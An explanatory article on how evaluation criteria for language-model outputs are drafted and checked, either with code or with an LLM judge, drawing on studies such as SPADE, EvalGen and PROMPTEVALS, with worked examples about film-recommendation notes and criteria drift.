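# Generating evaluation criteria for language-model outputs, as code checks or as judged rubrics

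## What a criterion is and the two ways to check it

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to an instruction, called the prompt. Companies that build products on these models often run one prompt thousands of times with different details filled in, which produces more text than anyone can read. They therefore grade the outputs automatically, so someone must first define a good output in terms a computer can apply. Most writing tasks have no single right answer to compare against. For example, two film recommendations can both be fine even if they share hardly a word.

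The usual way round this is to break "good" into separate requirements and test each one. A criterion is one such requirement, stated in words, for example "at most 100 words". A check, which some papers call an "assertion", is a procedure a computer runs to decide whether an output meets the criterion. A rubric is a list of criteria for one task or prompt, often with weights, and a checklist is a rubric of yes/no questions. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the rubric back to educational measurement, where teachers use it to turn a vague sense of quality into standards that other graders can reproduce. They distinguish three kinds of rubric. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions such as clarity and accuracy, and an atomic rubric consists of small propositions that are each either true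 of the output or not. Each atomic criterion needs only a yes or a no, as an ordinary software test does.

### One prompt and its criteria

*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that generates checks from a prompt's edit history. It uses the example of a film-streaming service that wants a short note telling each user why they should watch a particular film. The prompt, slightly shortened, tells the model to write a personalised recommendation of at most 100 words, name the film's genre and any cast members it shares with films the user has already watched, and mention no sensitive attribute of the user, such as race or ethnicity. That gives four fairly clear criteria: length, genre, shared cast and sensitive attributes. "Personalised" is arguably a fifth, but it is vague.

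A good output might read: "You loved Arrival, so try Her: thoughtful sci-fi about loneliness and love, again with Amy Adams."

Getting from the prompt to a grade for that note takes three steps, which are easy to confuse. First, someone states the criterion. Next, a person or a model implements it as a check. Finally, someone validates the check by grading a number of outputs by hand and comparing those grades with the check's results.

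Each step can go wrong even when the others go right. An earlier version of the film prompt said only that the note should be "concise", and Shankar and colleagues list three checks that a model might write for that word: no more than three sentences, no more than 25 words, or a question to another model about whether the note is concise. A two-sentence note of 40 words passes the first and fails the second. Only a person's grades can settle which check is right, so validation is a separate step. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) formalizes this step for checks graded by a model. The model receives the context and a single criterion and predicts 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. The researchers then compare the prediction with a human label for the same criterion.

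### Where criteria come from

A language model can draft criteria from the task prompt, implement criteria that a person has written, or infer them from graded examples.

The task prompt leaves out requirements that its writer took for granted or had not yet run into. The film prompt had no rule about sensitive attributes until its seventh and final version, so a model drafting criteria from the sixth could not have copied that rule.

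People who write criteria directly can add knowledge missing from the prompt, such as a legal duty or a common customer complaint. However, they cannot write down requirements that they will recognise only when they see an output break them. People's criteria change as they grade outputs. Shankar et al. (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, the paper that introduced the evaluation tool EvalGen.

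Graded examples are outputs that a person has marked good or bad, scored, or preferred to another output. They can reflect preferences that nobody has managed to put into words, but they can't reveal a rule that every graded output happens to follow. For example, if all the film notes in the graded sample are short, the sample gives no reason to keep a length check, even if the check is correct.

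### Checking with code

A code check uses only ordinary program code, such as a word count, a regular expression (a pattern for matching text), or a parser that tests whether the output is valid JSON, a common data format. Checking the length criterion takes two lines of Python.

```python
def short_enough(output):
    return len(output.split()) <= 100
```

Even a word count requires deciding what counts as a word. Python's `split` cuts the text at spaces and line breaks, so "sci-fi" is one word, "science fiction" is two, and a dash with a space on each side is also a word. This can decide the result for a note near the limit, but anyone can see the rule, and it never changes.

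The genre criterion looks just as easy. The service has each film's genre, so the check can search the note for it, ignoring capitalization.

```python
def names_genre(output, genre):
    return genre.lower() in output.lower()

note = ("You loved Arrival, so try Her: thoughtful sci-fi about "
        "loneliness and love, again with Amy Adams.")

names_genre(note, "science fiction")   # False
```

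The check fails the note even though the note names the genre, because "sci-fi" and "science fiction" are different strings. The same two lines can also pass a note that doesn't name the genre. If the genre is "war", any note that calls the film "award-winning" passes, because "award" contains "war". The version of this function printed in *SPADE* also passes every note about a film whose record has no genre, because it searches for an empty string, which Python finds in every text.

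A developer can patch all this. A list of synonyms would handle "sci-fi", but adding the abbreviation "SF" would make the check accept any note containing "satisfying", which has the letters "sf" in it, until the developer also told it to match whole words only. With enough patches the check becomes quite good, but it also grows longer than its original two lines.

The criterion about shared cast members falls in between. If the service holds cast lists, code can work out which actors the films have in common and look for their names. It is much harder for code to catch a note that credits an actor who is not in the film, because it would first have to pick out every personal name in the text. The check that Shankar and colleagues print for this criterion instead uses a model to answer two questions, whether the note mentions shared cast members and whether it gets them right.

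### Checking with a judge

String matching is almost useless for the rule on sensitive attributes. A search for "race" flags a note that describes a thriller as "a race against time" and misses "as a Korean-American viewer, you will love this". The developer wants to know what the note says about the user, and that depends on meaning.

The alternative is to put the question to a second language model, the judge. A judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one, but for a single requirement the simplest form is a yes/no question. A criterion with a check of this kind is a judged criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, publish an abridged version of the prompt they use for such questions. A judge question for the film notes, on the same pattern, could look like this:

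```
Decide whether one criterion is present in the note below.

Type: negative (the criterion describes a fault)
Criterion: The note mentions or hints at a sensitive attribute
of the user, such as race, ethnicity, religion or health.
Note: {output}

MET            the note does this
UNMET          the note does not do this
CANNOT_ASSESS  the note is missing or unreadable

Consider this criterion only, however good or bad the rest is.
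Reply in JSON with "criterion_status" and a one- or two-sentence
"explanation" that quotes the words you relied on.
```

A verdict of MET means that what the criterion describes is present. Here the criterion describes a fault, so a note passes when the verdict is UNMET. A developer who forgets to reverse the verdict will pass exactly the notes that should fail. Rewording the criterion as "the note mentions no sensitive attribute" avoids this mistake.

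The third verdict lets the judge avoid guessing. *Autorubric* lets the developer choose how to count it: skip the criterion, score it as zero, give partial credit, or treat it as a failure. Skipping seems less harmful for a criterion about style than for one about privacy.

The prompt covers one criterion, so a rubric of four judged criteria takes four calls to the model. Rao and Callison-Burch do this to stop the judge from mixing up criteria, for example by grading a charming note leniently on an unrelated point. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also recommends grading each dimension with its own isolated judge.

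### Joining the checks with "and"

The film service now has four checks and needs one decision per note. The strict rule joins the checks with "and", so a note passes only if it is short enough, names the genre, gets the shared cast right, and mentions no sensitive attribute. The requirements all apply at once, so a witty 60-word note with the right genre and actors is still unusable if it brings up the user's ethnicity.

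Unfortunately, this holds for mistaken checks too. The note about *Her* meets all four criteria but fails because of the naive genre check alone. Adding a check can't make a failed output pass, so it can only raise the number of wrongly failed outputs or leave it unchanged. Suppose each of the four checks wrongly fails one good note in ten. Together they wrongly fail one in ten if they all fail the same notes, four in ten if they all fail different notes, and about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) if their errors are independent.

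Weighting the criteria is a softer alternative to the strict rule. *Autorubric* divides the total weight of the criteria that are met by the total of the positive weights, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Faults have negative weights. If length, genre and cast each have a weight of 1 and a sensitive mention has a weight of −3, a note that misses only the genre scores 2/3. A note that meets all three but mentions the user's ethnicity scores (3 − 3)/3, which is 0. The second result matches the strict rule, but it depends on the chosen weight, since with −1 the same note would score 2/3.

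### Comparing the checks with a person's grades

To validate a set of checks, a person grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the checks run on the same sample. An output is flagged if at least one check fails it. Two numbers describe the result:

- coverage = bad outputs flagged ÷ all bad outputs
- false failure rate = good outputs flagged ÷ all good outputs

Either one is easy to perfect alone. A check that flags everything has a coverage of 1, and a check that flags nothing has a false failure rate of 0. Shankar and colleagues, in the EvalGen paper, therefore combine them in one figure, which they call alignment, by taking the harmonic mean of coverage and (1 − false failure rate):

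- alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Suppose a developer grades 10 film notes as bad and 10 as good, and the checks flag 6 of the bad ones and 1 of the good ones. Coverage is 6/10 = 0.60, and the false failure rate is 1/10 = 0.10. Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate, which is 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 ÷ (0.60 + 0.90) = 1.08 ÷ 1.50 = 0.72. An ordinary average would be 0.75, so the choice of mean barely matters here, but it does matter at the extremes. A check that flags everything gets 0.5 from the ordinary average and 0 from the harmonic mean.

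Alignment does not depend on how common bad outputs are, so it can hide a high proportion of false alarms. If the two rates stay the same but the sample holds 90 good notes and 10 bad ones, the checks flag 6 bad notes and 9 good ones. Alignment is still 0.72, but most of the alarms are false, which will matter more than the alignment score to a developer who has to read every flagged note.

The figures also describe a set of checks much better than a single check. If only two of the ten bad notes are too long, a perfect length check has a coverage of 0.20, since the other eight are bad for other reasons. To judge the length check alone, the person has to grade the notes on length. With only ten bad notes, each one changes the coverage by 0.10, so 0.60 and 0.70 differ by a single note.

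### What differs between code and a judge

Code gives the same answer every time it runs on the same output, but a judge may not. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automatically generated rubrics, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 mini eight times on the same responses and criteria, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of the criteria. Under the "and" rule, the remaining instability accumulates across criteria. If the unstable verdicts fell at random, about a quarter of outputs graded on ten criteria would have at least one verdict that changed between runs. A repeatable check can still be wrong, as the naive genre check is when it fails "sci-fi" on every run.

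Counting words with code costs almost nothing. A judge needs one model call per criterion per output, or several if a panel of judges votes, but each call can be very cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch used a judge's scores to train another model and paid about $12 for 50 training steps. Based on the batch sizes they report, that covered roughly 95,000 verdicts, at about a hundredth of a cent each. Time may be a tighter limit than money for a service that checks each note before the user sees it.

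A programmer can read `names_genre` and predict what it will do with "sci-fi" before running it. Nobody can do that with a judge, because reading its prompt doesn't show how the model reaches a verdict. The explanation it returns is more text from the same model, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn that it may be a rationalisation after the fact. To find out how a judge treats "sci-fi", the developer has to run it, preferably on many notes.

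A judge can, however, handle differences in wording. *Autorubric*'s prompt includes an instruction to accept statements that mean the same thing, so "sci-fi", "science fiction" and "a story about falling in love with an operating system" can all count as naming the genre. Whether the last of these should count depends on what the criterion is meant to require. The string match rejects it without anyone having considered the question, while a judge has to decide unless the developer states the criterion more precisely.

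## What developers' own prompts ask to have checked

Few developers publish the criteria they use to grade outputs, but thousands have published their prompts, and most prompts contain requirements. Several research groups have collected and sorted these requirements to find out what people want from an output.

### Edits as a record of failures

If a developer adds "don't reference race in your answer" to a prompt already in use, an earlier output probably mentioned someone's race. In *SPADE*, Shankar and colleagues treat such edits as a record of failures the developer has seen. Their system compares each version of a prompt with the previous one, sentence by sentence, and takes every added sentence as a possible source of criteria. In the film prompt, version three asked for a "concise" note and version four added "not exceeding 100 words", presumably because the notes were still too long.

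Comparing prompt versions also recovers requirements that are missing from the final prompt. Developers often cut instructions to save money on each call but expect the model to behave as before, so criteria drafted from the last version alone would miss those requirements. But developers also cut instructions they no longer want, and the two kinds of deletion look the same in the text.

For each edit, the system calls GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, twice. The first call contains the changed lines and a list of things to look for, such as an output format, a count or a required tone. GPT-4 returns criteria in words, each with a category and the part of the prompt it came from. The second call contains these criteria, the full prompt, and a sample input and output. GPT-4 then writes Python functions to check the criteria. A function may ask a model a yes/no question if code alone seems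 too crude. GPT-4 should write several alternative functions for a vague criterion, so "concise" got three different checks.

Shankar and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for the functions directly. In January 2024, it left out several checks that the edits clearly called for, so they split the task in two, though they thought newer models might already manage it in one step. To save model calls, their instructions also let GPT-4 combine two similar criteria in one function, whereas *Autorubric* makes one call per criterion. When the answer to a combined check is no, the developer can't tell which of the two criteria failed.

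The method produces many candidates, sometimes more than 50 from a few versions, and a later step uses graded outputs to choose among them.

### Nine kinds of edit

To find out what developers change, Shankar and colleagues studied 19 applications built by users of LangChain, a company that makes tools for developing software on top of language models. The applications ranged from a statistics tutor to a writer of marketing emails, and each prompt had between 3 and 11 versions. Two of the researchers sorted the edits by hand, revising their categories four times, and ended up with nine. GPT-4 could apply the categories fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 against the researchers' own labels. (F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the model's labels were right, and how many of the right labels it found.)

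The examples below come from *SPADE*. The last column is inferred from their wording, because Shankar and colleagues did not sort the categories by kind of check.

| Kind of edit | Example | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Response format | "Start response with 'You might like'" | Code |
| Quantity | "Keep note under 100 words" | Code |
| Inclusion | "Mention movie awards/acclaim" | Code for a fixed phrase, a judge for a topic |
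| Exclusion | "Avoid movie plot spoilers" | Code for a fixed phrase, a judge for anything open-ended |
| Qualitative criteria | "Maintain friendly, positive tone" | A judge |
| Example demonstration | A sample response for sci-fi fans | Code for the layout, a judge for the rest |
| Workflow description | "First, analyze viewing history" | Often nothing, if the step leaves no trace in the output |
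| Data integration | A new placeholder for the user's reviews | A judge, if the output has to use the data |
| Prompt clarification | "Discuss" becomes "Explain" | Usually nothing new to check |

About 35% of the labels were structural, meaning that the edit specified an output format or tidied the prompt, and about 65% concerned content. This split doesn't match the one between code checks and judged rubrics. Some structural edits, such as an added line break, give nothing to check, and a string search can check a content edit that asks for a particular phrase.

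Inclusions and exclusions are the hard cases because some are easy to check and others are very difficult. String search fails on spoilers for the same reason it fails on sensitive attributes.

### The public release and the word "unrelated"

In November 2023 Shankar and colleagues released the part of the system that generates checks as a small web application. By the time they wrote their paper, people had run it more than 2,000 times on their own prompts, in fields including medicine, education, cooking and finance. Each run produced between 1 and 10 checks, with an average of 3.3. Most runs involved a single version of a prompt, so they reveal little about the value of edit histories, but they show what a wider group of developers asked for.

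Instructions about what to include or exclude led to the most criteria. One shopping assistant had to find products with all the features the customer asked for. A customer-support agent had to give word-for-word quotes from the company's documents that were relevant to the question. Code can check that the quotes are exact by searching the documents for them, but a judge has to decide whether they are relevant.

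Some developers also wanted to hide the application's inner workings from its users. In one prompt, the developer told the model to query a particular database but not to mention it in the summary. The system turned this instruction into a correct check, since code can search for the database's name.

It did much worse with a common instruction in chatbot prompts, to avoid anything unrelated to the user's question. GPT-4 wrote code that searched the output for phrases such as "unrelated" and "I'm sorry, I did not find anything related", although it could have written a question for a judge.

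Suppose a bank's chatbot answers a question about overdraft fees with three paragraphs on football. The answer contains neither phrase. If the check treats a match as a failure, it passes the football answer and fails a polite refusal to discuss football. If it requires a match, it fails every ordinary answer about overdrafts. Either way, the check detects statements about relevance rather than relevance itself. It also runs without errors, so a developer who didn't read the code would get no warning.

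The published prompt for the first step may contribute to this kind of mistake, because it describes an exclusion as a keyword that responses should never mention. The link is uncertain, though, because the web application used an earlier set of prompts.

### Twelve thousand criteria from public prompts

Nineteen applications are too few to say how common each kind of criterion is. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger collection, with 2,087 prompts and 12,623 criteria, or about six per prompt. The prompts come from a May 2024 snapshot of a public library where LangChain's users share them. The researchers left out prompts that described no real task, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

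GPT-4o wrote the criteria for the developers' prompts in three steps. It first drafted a list for each prompt, guided by constraint types that other researchers had drawn up after interviewing 51 developers. Human reviewers checked these drafts for a sample of 20 prompts and found an average of 1.35 criteria to add and 1.1 to remove per list. In the second step, GPT-4o therefore looked for requirements stated in the prompt but missing from the list. In the third, it removed criteria that were incorrect, redundant, irrelevant or hard to validate.

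The final lists needed far fewer corrections. Reviewers checked 200 of them, adding fewer than 0.02 criteria per list and removing fewer than 0.2. This is good evidence that the lists match the text of the prompts, but somewhat weaker evidence that they are complete, because someone editing a finished list will probably notice fewer gaps than someone writing one from scratch.

The third step also biases the collection towards criteria that are easy to check. For a prompt that asks for highlights from a financial table, Vir and colleagues call "no more than five highlights" a good criterion. They reject "specific and not overly broad" as too vague. They also reject correct spelling because it applies to every task, though a company that sends these highlights to clients would presumably still care about it.

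Vir and colleagues also chart the criteria by type. The bars add up to 10,476 rather than 12,623, so the shares below are out of 10,476.

| Type of criterion | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | 2,393 | 22.8% |
| Adhere to instructions, adding nothing unrequested | 1,850 | 17.7% |
| Stay on topic | 1,256 | 12.0% |
| Include certain terms or content | 1,224 | 11.7% |
| Style, tone or persona | 883 | 8.4% |
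| Stay truthful | 836 | 8.0% |
| Length | 679 | 6.5% |
| Follow a grammar, dialect or context | 656 | 6.3% |
| Exclude certain terms, items or actions | 384 | 3.7% |
| Choose from a fixed list of options | 315 | 3.0% |

Code is well suited to checking structured output, length and fixed options, which together make up about 32%. Inclusions, exclusions and grammar add another 22%, some of which code can check. The remaining 46% or so concerns instructions, topic, style and truth, which mostly need a judge. This division is rough because a label such as "adhere to instructions" can cover almost anything, including a few requirements that code could test.

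### Prompts from GitHub

LangChain's users might not be typical, so a second source is useful. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) analysed 2,163 prompts from applications on GitHub, using only projects with at least five stars and an update within the past year. About 40% of the prompts specified an output format or style, and 36% contained other constraints. A language model labelled the prompts. In a sample checked by hand, 86% of its individual labels were right, but it got every label right for only 66% of prompts.

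Exclusions made up 46.0% of the constraints, inclusions 35.6% and word counts 10.5%. In *PROMPTEVALS*, exclusions are under 4%, but much of the difference probably comes from the labels. Mao and colleagues count "don't try to make up an answer" as an exclusion, while the same sentence fits "stay truthful" in the *PROMPTEVALS* scheme. One *PROMPTEVALS* criterion forbids any additional comments in the output but is labeled "adhere to instructions". So neither percentage is a good guide to how much a string search could check, which depends on what each prompt forbids. A parser can enforce "Never write any query other than a select" (a command that only reads from a database), but not "Do not generate redundant information".

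Even a format requirement can leave code with little to test. Of the GitHub prompts that required JSON, 36% specified only the format, without naming any fields. Code can check that such an output parses, but not that it contains the right information.

The most recent analysis, in Mao and Chen's *IFHierBench* (2026), used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to label prompts from the same GitHub collection. Mao and Chen kept 1,232 prompts with at least one explicit constraint on the output. About half (50.8%) asked for free-form text, 15.0% for labelled sections, 14.0% for JSON, 12.7% for lists and 8.9% for Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists. On average, output constraints made up 46.4% of a prompt's text.

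Mao and Chen also found that 411 of the 606 prompts that specified a format (67.8%) nested at least one structure inside another, such as a list inside a JSON field. Nesting makes naive code checks less reliable. In one of their examples, the "Highlights" section of a financial report has to mention "YoY", short for year on year. A search of the whole report passes if "YoY" occurs anywhere, even if the report has no Highlights section. Their checkers find the right section first and fail the output if that section is missing.

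Mao and Chen cite earlier work for the claim that over 80% of the constraints in developers' prompts are objectively verifiable, but code would cover only about 54% of the criteria charted in *PROMPTEVALS*, even if it could handle every inclusion, exclusion and grammar rule. Mao and Chen also argue that prompts have become more layered as models have improved. This is plausible, but the GitHub collection dates from January 2024, so a 2026 analysis of it can't show a trend.

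### Scoring models against the reference criteria

*PROMPTEVALS* is also a test of how well a model can draft criteria from a prompt, with the three-step GPT-4o lists as the reference answers. Two people can word the same criterion differently, so Vir and colleagues compare meanings. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and 1 is a perfect match. The score has three parts:

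- recall = the average, over the reference criteria, of each one's similarity to the closest drafted criterion
- precision = the average, over the drafted criteria, of each one's similarity to the closest reference criterion
- semantic F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4o scored 0.681 when asked for criteria in a single step. The researchers then trained two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 1,252 of the prompts and their reference lists. Training raised Mistral's score from 0.409 to 0.820 and Llama's from 0.361 to 0.824. The trained models took roughly 3 to 4 seconds per prompt, compared with nearly 9 for GPT-4o, which is useful for a tool that suggests new criteria after every edit.

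Vir and colleagues summarise this as an average gain of 20.93% over GPT-4o. The gain is relative: 0.820 is 20.4% more than 0.681, and 0.824 is 21.0% more. In absolute terms the difference is about 0.14. (The two relative gains actually average 20.7%, so the headline figure is slightly off.)

The scale effectively starts well above zero, so a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of the criteria were right. One prompt in the collection is for drafting a paper one sentence at a time, with three numbered options for each sentence. Before training, Mistral produced a generic list of qualities, such as coherence, politeness and spelling, that didn't mention the three options. The list still scored 0.34, though it would be nearly useless as a set of checks.

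The trained models learned to produce lists like the reference lists, which is impressive for their size, and they dropped most of the generic filler. But they were trained on lists from the same process that produced the reference lists, and single-step GPT-4o was not, so some of their lead may come from matching the usual length and phrasing. GPT-4o wrote 7.6 criteria per prompt, compared with 6.0 in the reference lists and 6.3 from the trained Mistral.

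Similarity is also a loose standard for criteria that have to become checks. "At most 100 words" and "at least 100 words" would probably get similar vectors, though they are opposite requirements. The measure also doesn't penalize repetition, since a second copy of a good criterion is as close to the reference as the first. Most importantly, the test never applies the criteria to outputs, so even a perfect match with the reference wouldn't show whether a model's criteria catch the outputs that developers would reject.

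### What the prompts leave out

All the LangChain evidence comes from people who chose to use one company's tools or share their prompts in its library, and some of the researchers work for that company. The library's mix of topics is also unusual, with 29 prompts about horse racing analytics and only 18 about customer support. The GitHub prompts widen the sample, but they are also public. A bank's internal prompts, with its legal and compliance rules, are unlikely to appear in either place. All the prompts date from May 2024 or earlier, when models were much weaker and developers may have had to spell out more.

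There is also little evidence that developers adopted the generated checks. *SPADE* counts over 2,000 runs, which its abstract calls pipelines, though one person can run the same prompt several times. Users downloaded the checks in 48 of those runs, or about 2%. They could also copy the code from the screen, which nobody measured, so the true figure may be much higher. A download shows only that someone wanted to keep the file. The best evidence of use is that a fashion startup ran the checks in production on tens of thousands of outputs a day.

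No user of the web application clicked the "thumbs down" button, but Shankar and colleagues sensibly don't take this as proof of quality. People are not very good at spotting wrong checks. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged machine-written statements of what a function's result should satisfy. They recognised 74% of the correct statements but did much worse on the incorrect ones. Poor explanations made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

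The requirements that prompts leave unstated are a larger gap. For *TRUEBench* (2025), a test of models as workplace assistants, annotators wrote checklists for 1,329 prompts, then compared their own verdicts on responses with those of a judge that used the checklists. If the judge passed a response that the annotator considered a failure, and no item covered the fault, the annotator added the missing item, which could be a requirement that the prompt had only implied. Annotators also relaxed or deleted items that were too strict and failed responses they thought were fine.

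## What people do when they build evaluators

Prompts show which requirements developers wrote down, but not how they chose those requirements or whether they were satisfied with the resulting checks. Several research groups have therefore observed or interviewed people building evaluators. The best-known study is of EvalGen, which Shankar and colleagues built in 2024 inside ChainForge, an open-source tool for testing prompts. Like SPADE, EvalGen has a model write many candidate checks, but it also asks the user to edit the criteria and grade outputs during the process.

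### From a prompt to a report card

An EvalGen user starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. The user can let GPT-4 infer criteria from the prompt, write criteria by hand, or grade at least five outputs first. Each option leads to a list of criteria, and each criterion has a title, a description and a switch for checking it with code or a judge. The user can change any of these, delete criteria or add new ones.

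GPT-4 then writes one or more candidate checks for each criterion, either Python functions or prompts for a judge. While the user waits, EvalGen collects grades by showing one output at a time for the user to mark good or bad, with an optional note on what is wrong. The user can stop at any time by pressing a button labelled "I'm Tired".

Each grade applies to the whole output, so a good grade carries more information than a bad one. When a user marks a film note as good, EvalGen treats the note as meeting every criterion and lowers the ranking of any genre check that fails it. A bad grade doesn't show whether the problem is the note's length, genre, cast or treatment of the user's privacy.

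At the end, a report card shows, for each criterion, the candidate that best matches the grades, along with the coverage and false failure rate of the whole set. The user can also look at the rejected candidates, then run the chosen checks on every output. Shankar and colleagues admit that this can't fully validate a judge, because that would mean grading every output by hand, which is the work the judge is supposed to save.

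### Nine practitioners and 100 tweets

Shankar and colleagues advertised on Twitter for people interested in "who validates the validators" and took the first nine who had built language-model products for companies. The nine included software engineers, startup executives and consultants. People who answer an advertisement like this probably care more about evaluation than most developers do.

The researchers gave participants 100 tweets and a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The prompt's instructions were to extract up to three well-known entities from a tweet, excluding hashtags, describe each entity in a sentence, and return a Markdown list. Participants used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then had a short interview. Three of them changed the prompt, and one of those three switched to a different task.

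Six participants began by having EvalGen generate criteria. One wrote a criterion before asking for generated ones, and two graded 5 to 10 outputs first. Participants typically removed some of the suggested criteria and added one or two of their own. They usually kept EvalGen's choice between code and a judge, even in the rare cases where it proposed a judge for counting words.

In their April 2024 preprint, Shankar and colleagues report that eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. The ninth got some suggestions that made no sense, such as response latency, which no check can measure from an output's text. Another participant was put off by a list of seven criteria, but deleted a few and found that the rest covered everything.

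This is good evidence that suggestions help people get started, but weaker evidence that they are complete, because participants compared them with needs they hadn't finished working out. One of the two participants who graded first said grading had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. Another, who hadn't graded first, thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

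Opinions of the finished checks were much more mixed. Participants rated the statement "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their answers ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. The participant who answered 1 had earlier called the automatic criteria "sweet", so someone can like a list of criteria but dislike the checks that implement it. According to the preprint, participants gave low ratings mainly because they were still unsure of their own criteria while they graded.

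The preprint also describes how people reviewed the results for outputs they hadn't graded, which EvalGen displays in a table with a row for each output and a column for each check. Only one participant read across the rows. The others typically went down each column, looking for outputs that failed that check. This is a quick way to find false alarms, but it misses any bad output that passed every check, so they wouldn't notice poor coverage.

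### Criteria drift

Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they revised those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues saw two forms of this criteria drift, both in the same five participants. Sometimes a participant noticed a new kind of fault and wanted to add a criterion for it, which was awkward in EvalGen because they had to finish the round and start again. At other times, a participant reinterpreted an existing criterion.

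For example, two participants wanted the extracted entities to be proper nouns. At first they marked an output as bad if any entity wasn't one, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or got used to a mediocre model. The study can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters when the developer switches to a better model, which might meet the stricter rule easily.

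The hashtag rule caused a different problem. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, but it can mean two things when a tweet contains "#Nike". One participant, whom the paper calls P5, didn't want Nike extracted at all. P9 wanted Nike extracted, but without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which amounts to this:

```python
def no_hashtags(output):
    return "#" not in output
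```

The check matched P9's grades but not P5's. P5 could have graded all 100 outputs without getting a better check, because every candidate relied on the same reading of the criterion. P5's version would need the tweet as well as the output, because the output alone doesn't show whether "Nike" came from a hashtag. P5 was able to refine the criterion only after grading several outputs.

Drift can also make the grades unreliable. One participant twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't think it was bad. EvalGen then used those grades to choose checks.

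### Can anyone fix the criteria in advance?

From these observations, Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine criteria completely before a person has judged some outputs. Because they say "completely", a single overlooked rule is enough to confirm the claim, and criteria written in advance could still be mostly right. For example, a person can decide to check for a maximum of three entities before seeing any tweets.

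The study shows that drift happens, even among experienced people on a fairly simple task. It can't show that drift is unavoidable, and it gives little evidence of how common it is. Even if the nine participants were a random sample of practitioners, five out of nine would be compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 86%. The participants were also working on someone else's task, and people may have firmer views about their own products.

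Criteria might settle if people had longer than 40 minutes. Shankar and colleagues reply that the criteria changed in response to the outputs, so new outputs can always change them again, much as new cases keep testing how courts read a law. This argument is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement, and changes could still become rare. If the outputs stay similar, a person should eventually stop finding anything surprising in them, at least until someone changes the prompt or the model.

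In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people with experience of automated evaluators refined a model's scores for texts such as essays and CVs. They discovered criteria as they went, and one wondered whether the list would ever be exhaustive. Much of this material was not model output, so the drift in criteria probably comes from reading examples in general. The study isn't fully independent of the EvalGen study because they share several researchers.

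Chopra and colleagues then built Attune, a system that compares texts in pairs and derives criteria from the comparisons. Eight domain experts tried it, including an emergency surgeon and a teaching assistant. They quickly came to trust the derived criteria and seldom deleted any, but they added some. The teaching assistant added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors after reading essays where these seemed to matter.

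Some of that trust had a weak basis. Three experts added a criterion of their own, saw that no text in the collection met it, and felt reassured that Attune's list was exhaustive. They had learned only that one addition made no difference. People may stop changing the criteria because they have found the right ones or because they have stopped looking for better ones.

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) asked six people to write a rubric, apply it immediately to a piece of writing, and revise it until they were satisfied. They took an average of 1.9 rounds of revision. One participant noticed that a criterion for organization was also measuring grammar, and narrowed it. People may therefore settle on criteria quite quickly when they can test them immediately, though these participants saw only a few texts. One participant found it overwhelming to judge a rubric and an essay at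 the same time, so some people may have stopped revising because they were tired.

A separate experiment in *iRULER* compared three kinds of feedback for people writing rubrics. The 36 participants got plain-text comments, scores against a "rubric of rubrics", or those scores with explanations and suggested changes. Rubrics averaged 86 out of 100 in the group that got explanations and suggestions, 80 with scores alone, and 78 with comments. A language model assigned these marks using the rubric of rubrics, which may favour people who had been coached on it, but the gap was similar under a second scoring method. Participants liked scores without explanations least.

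The longest study, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers drafted criteria from online guidance, found them too generic, and ran three workshops with two teaching experts in each. The experts compared a judge's scores with their own opinions and clarified the criteria's wording and scales. They made no major structural changes to the criteria after using the chatbot themselves, which seems at first to count against drift.

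However, the experts couldn't rerun the judge on their edited criteria, which Szymanski and colleagues say is why the edits stayed small. The workshops also lasted only 90 minutes each. When the team later asked experts to grade whole conversations, the work was so tedious that the developers took it over. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if experts graded outputs for 12 weeks.

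### Unstable grades under stable criteria

People can change their grades without changing their criteria. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two sets of overall ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. Yet the weights the researchers gave to eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, did not change significantly.

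Despite the paper's title, this looks more like inconsistency than drift in one direction. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, too little to distinguish from no change. The result also covers only part of what happened with EvalGen, because the set of eight criteria was fixed.

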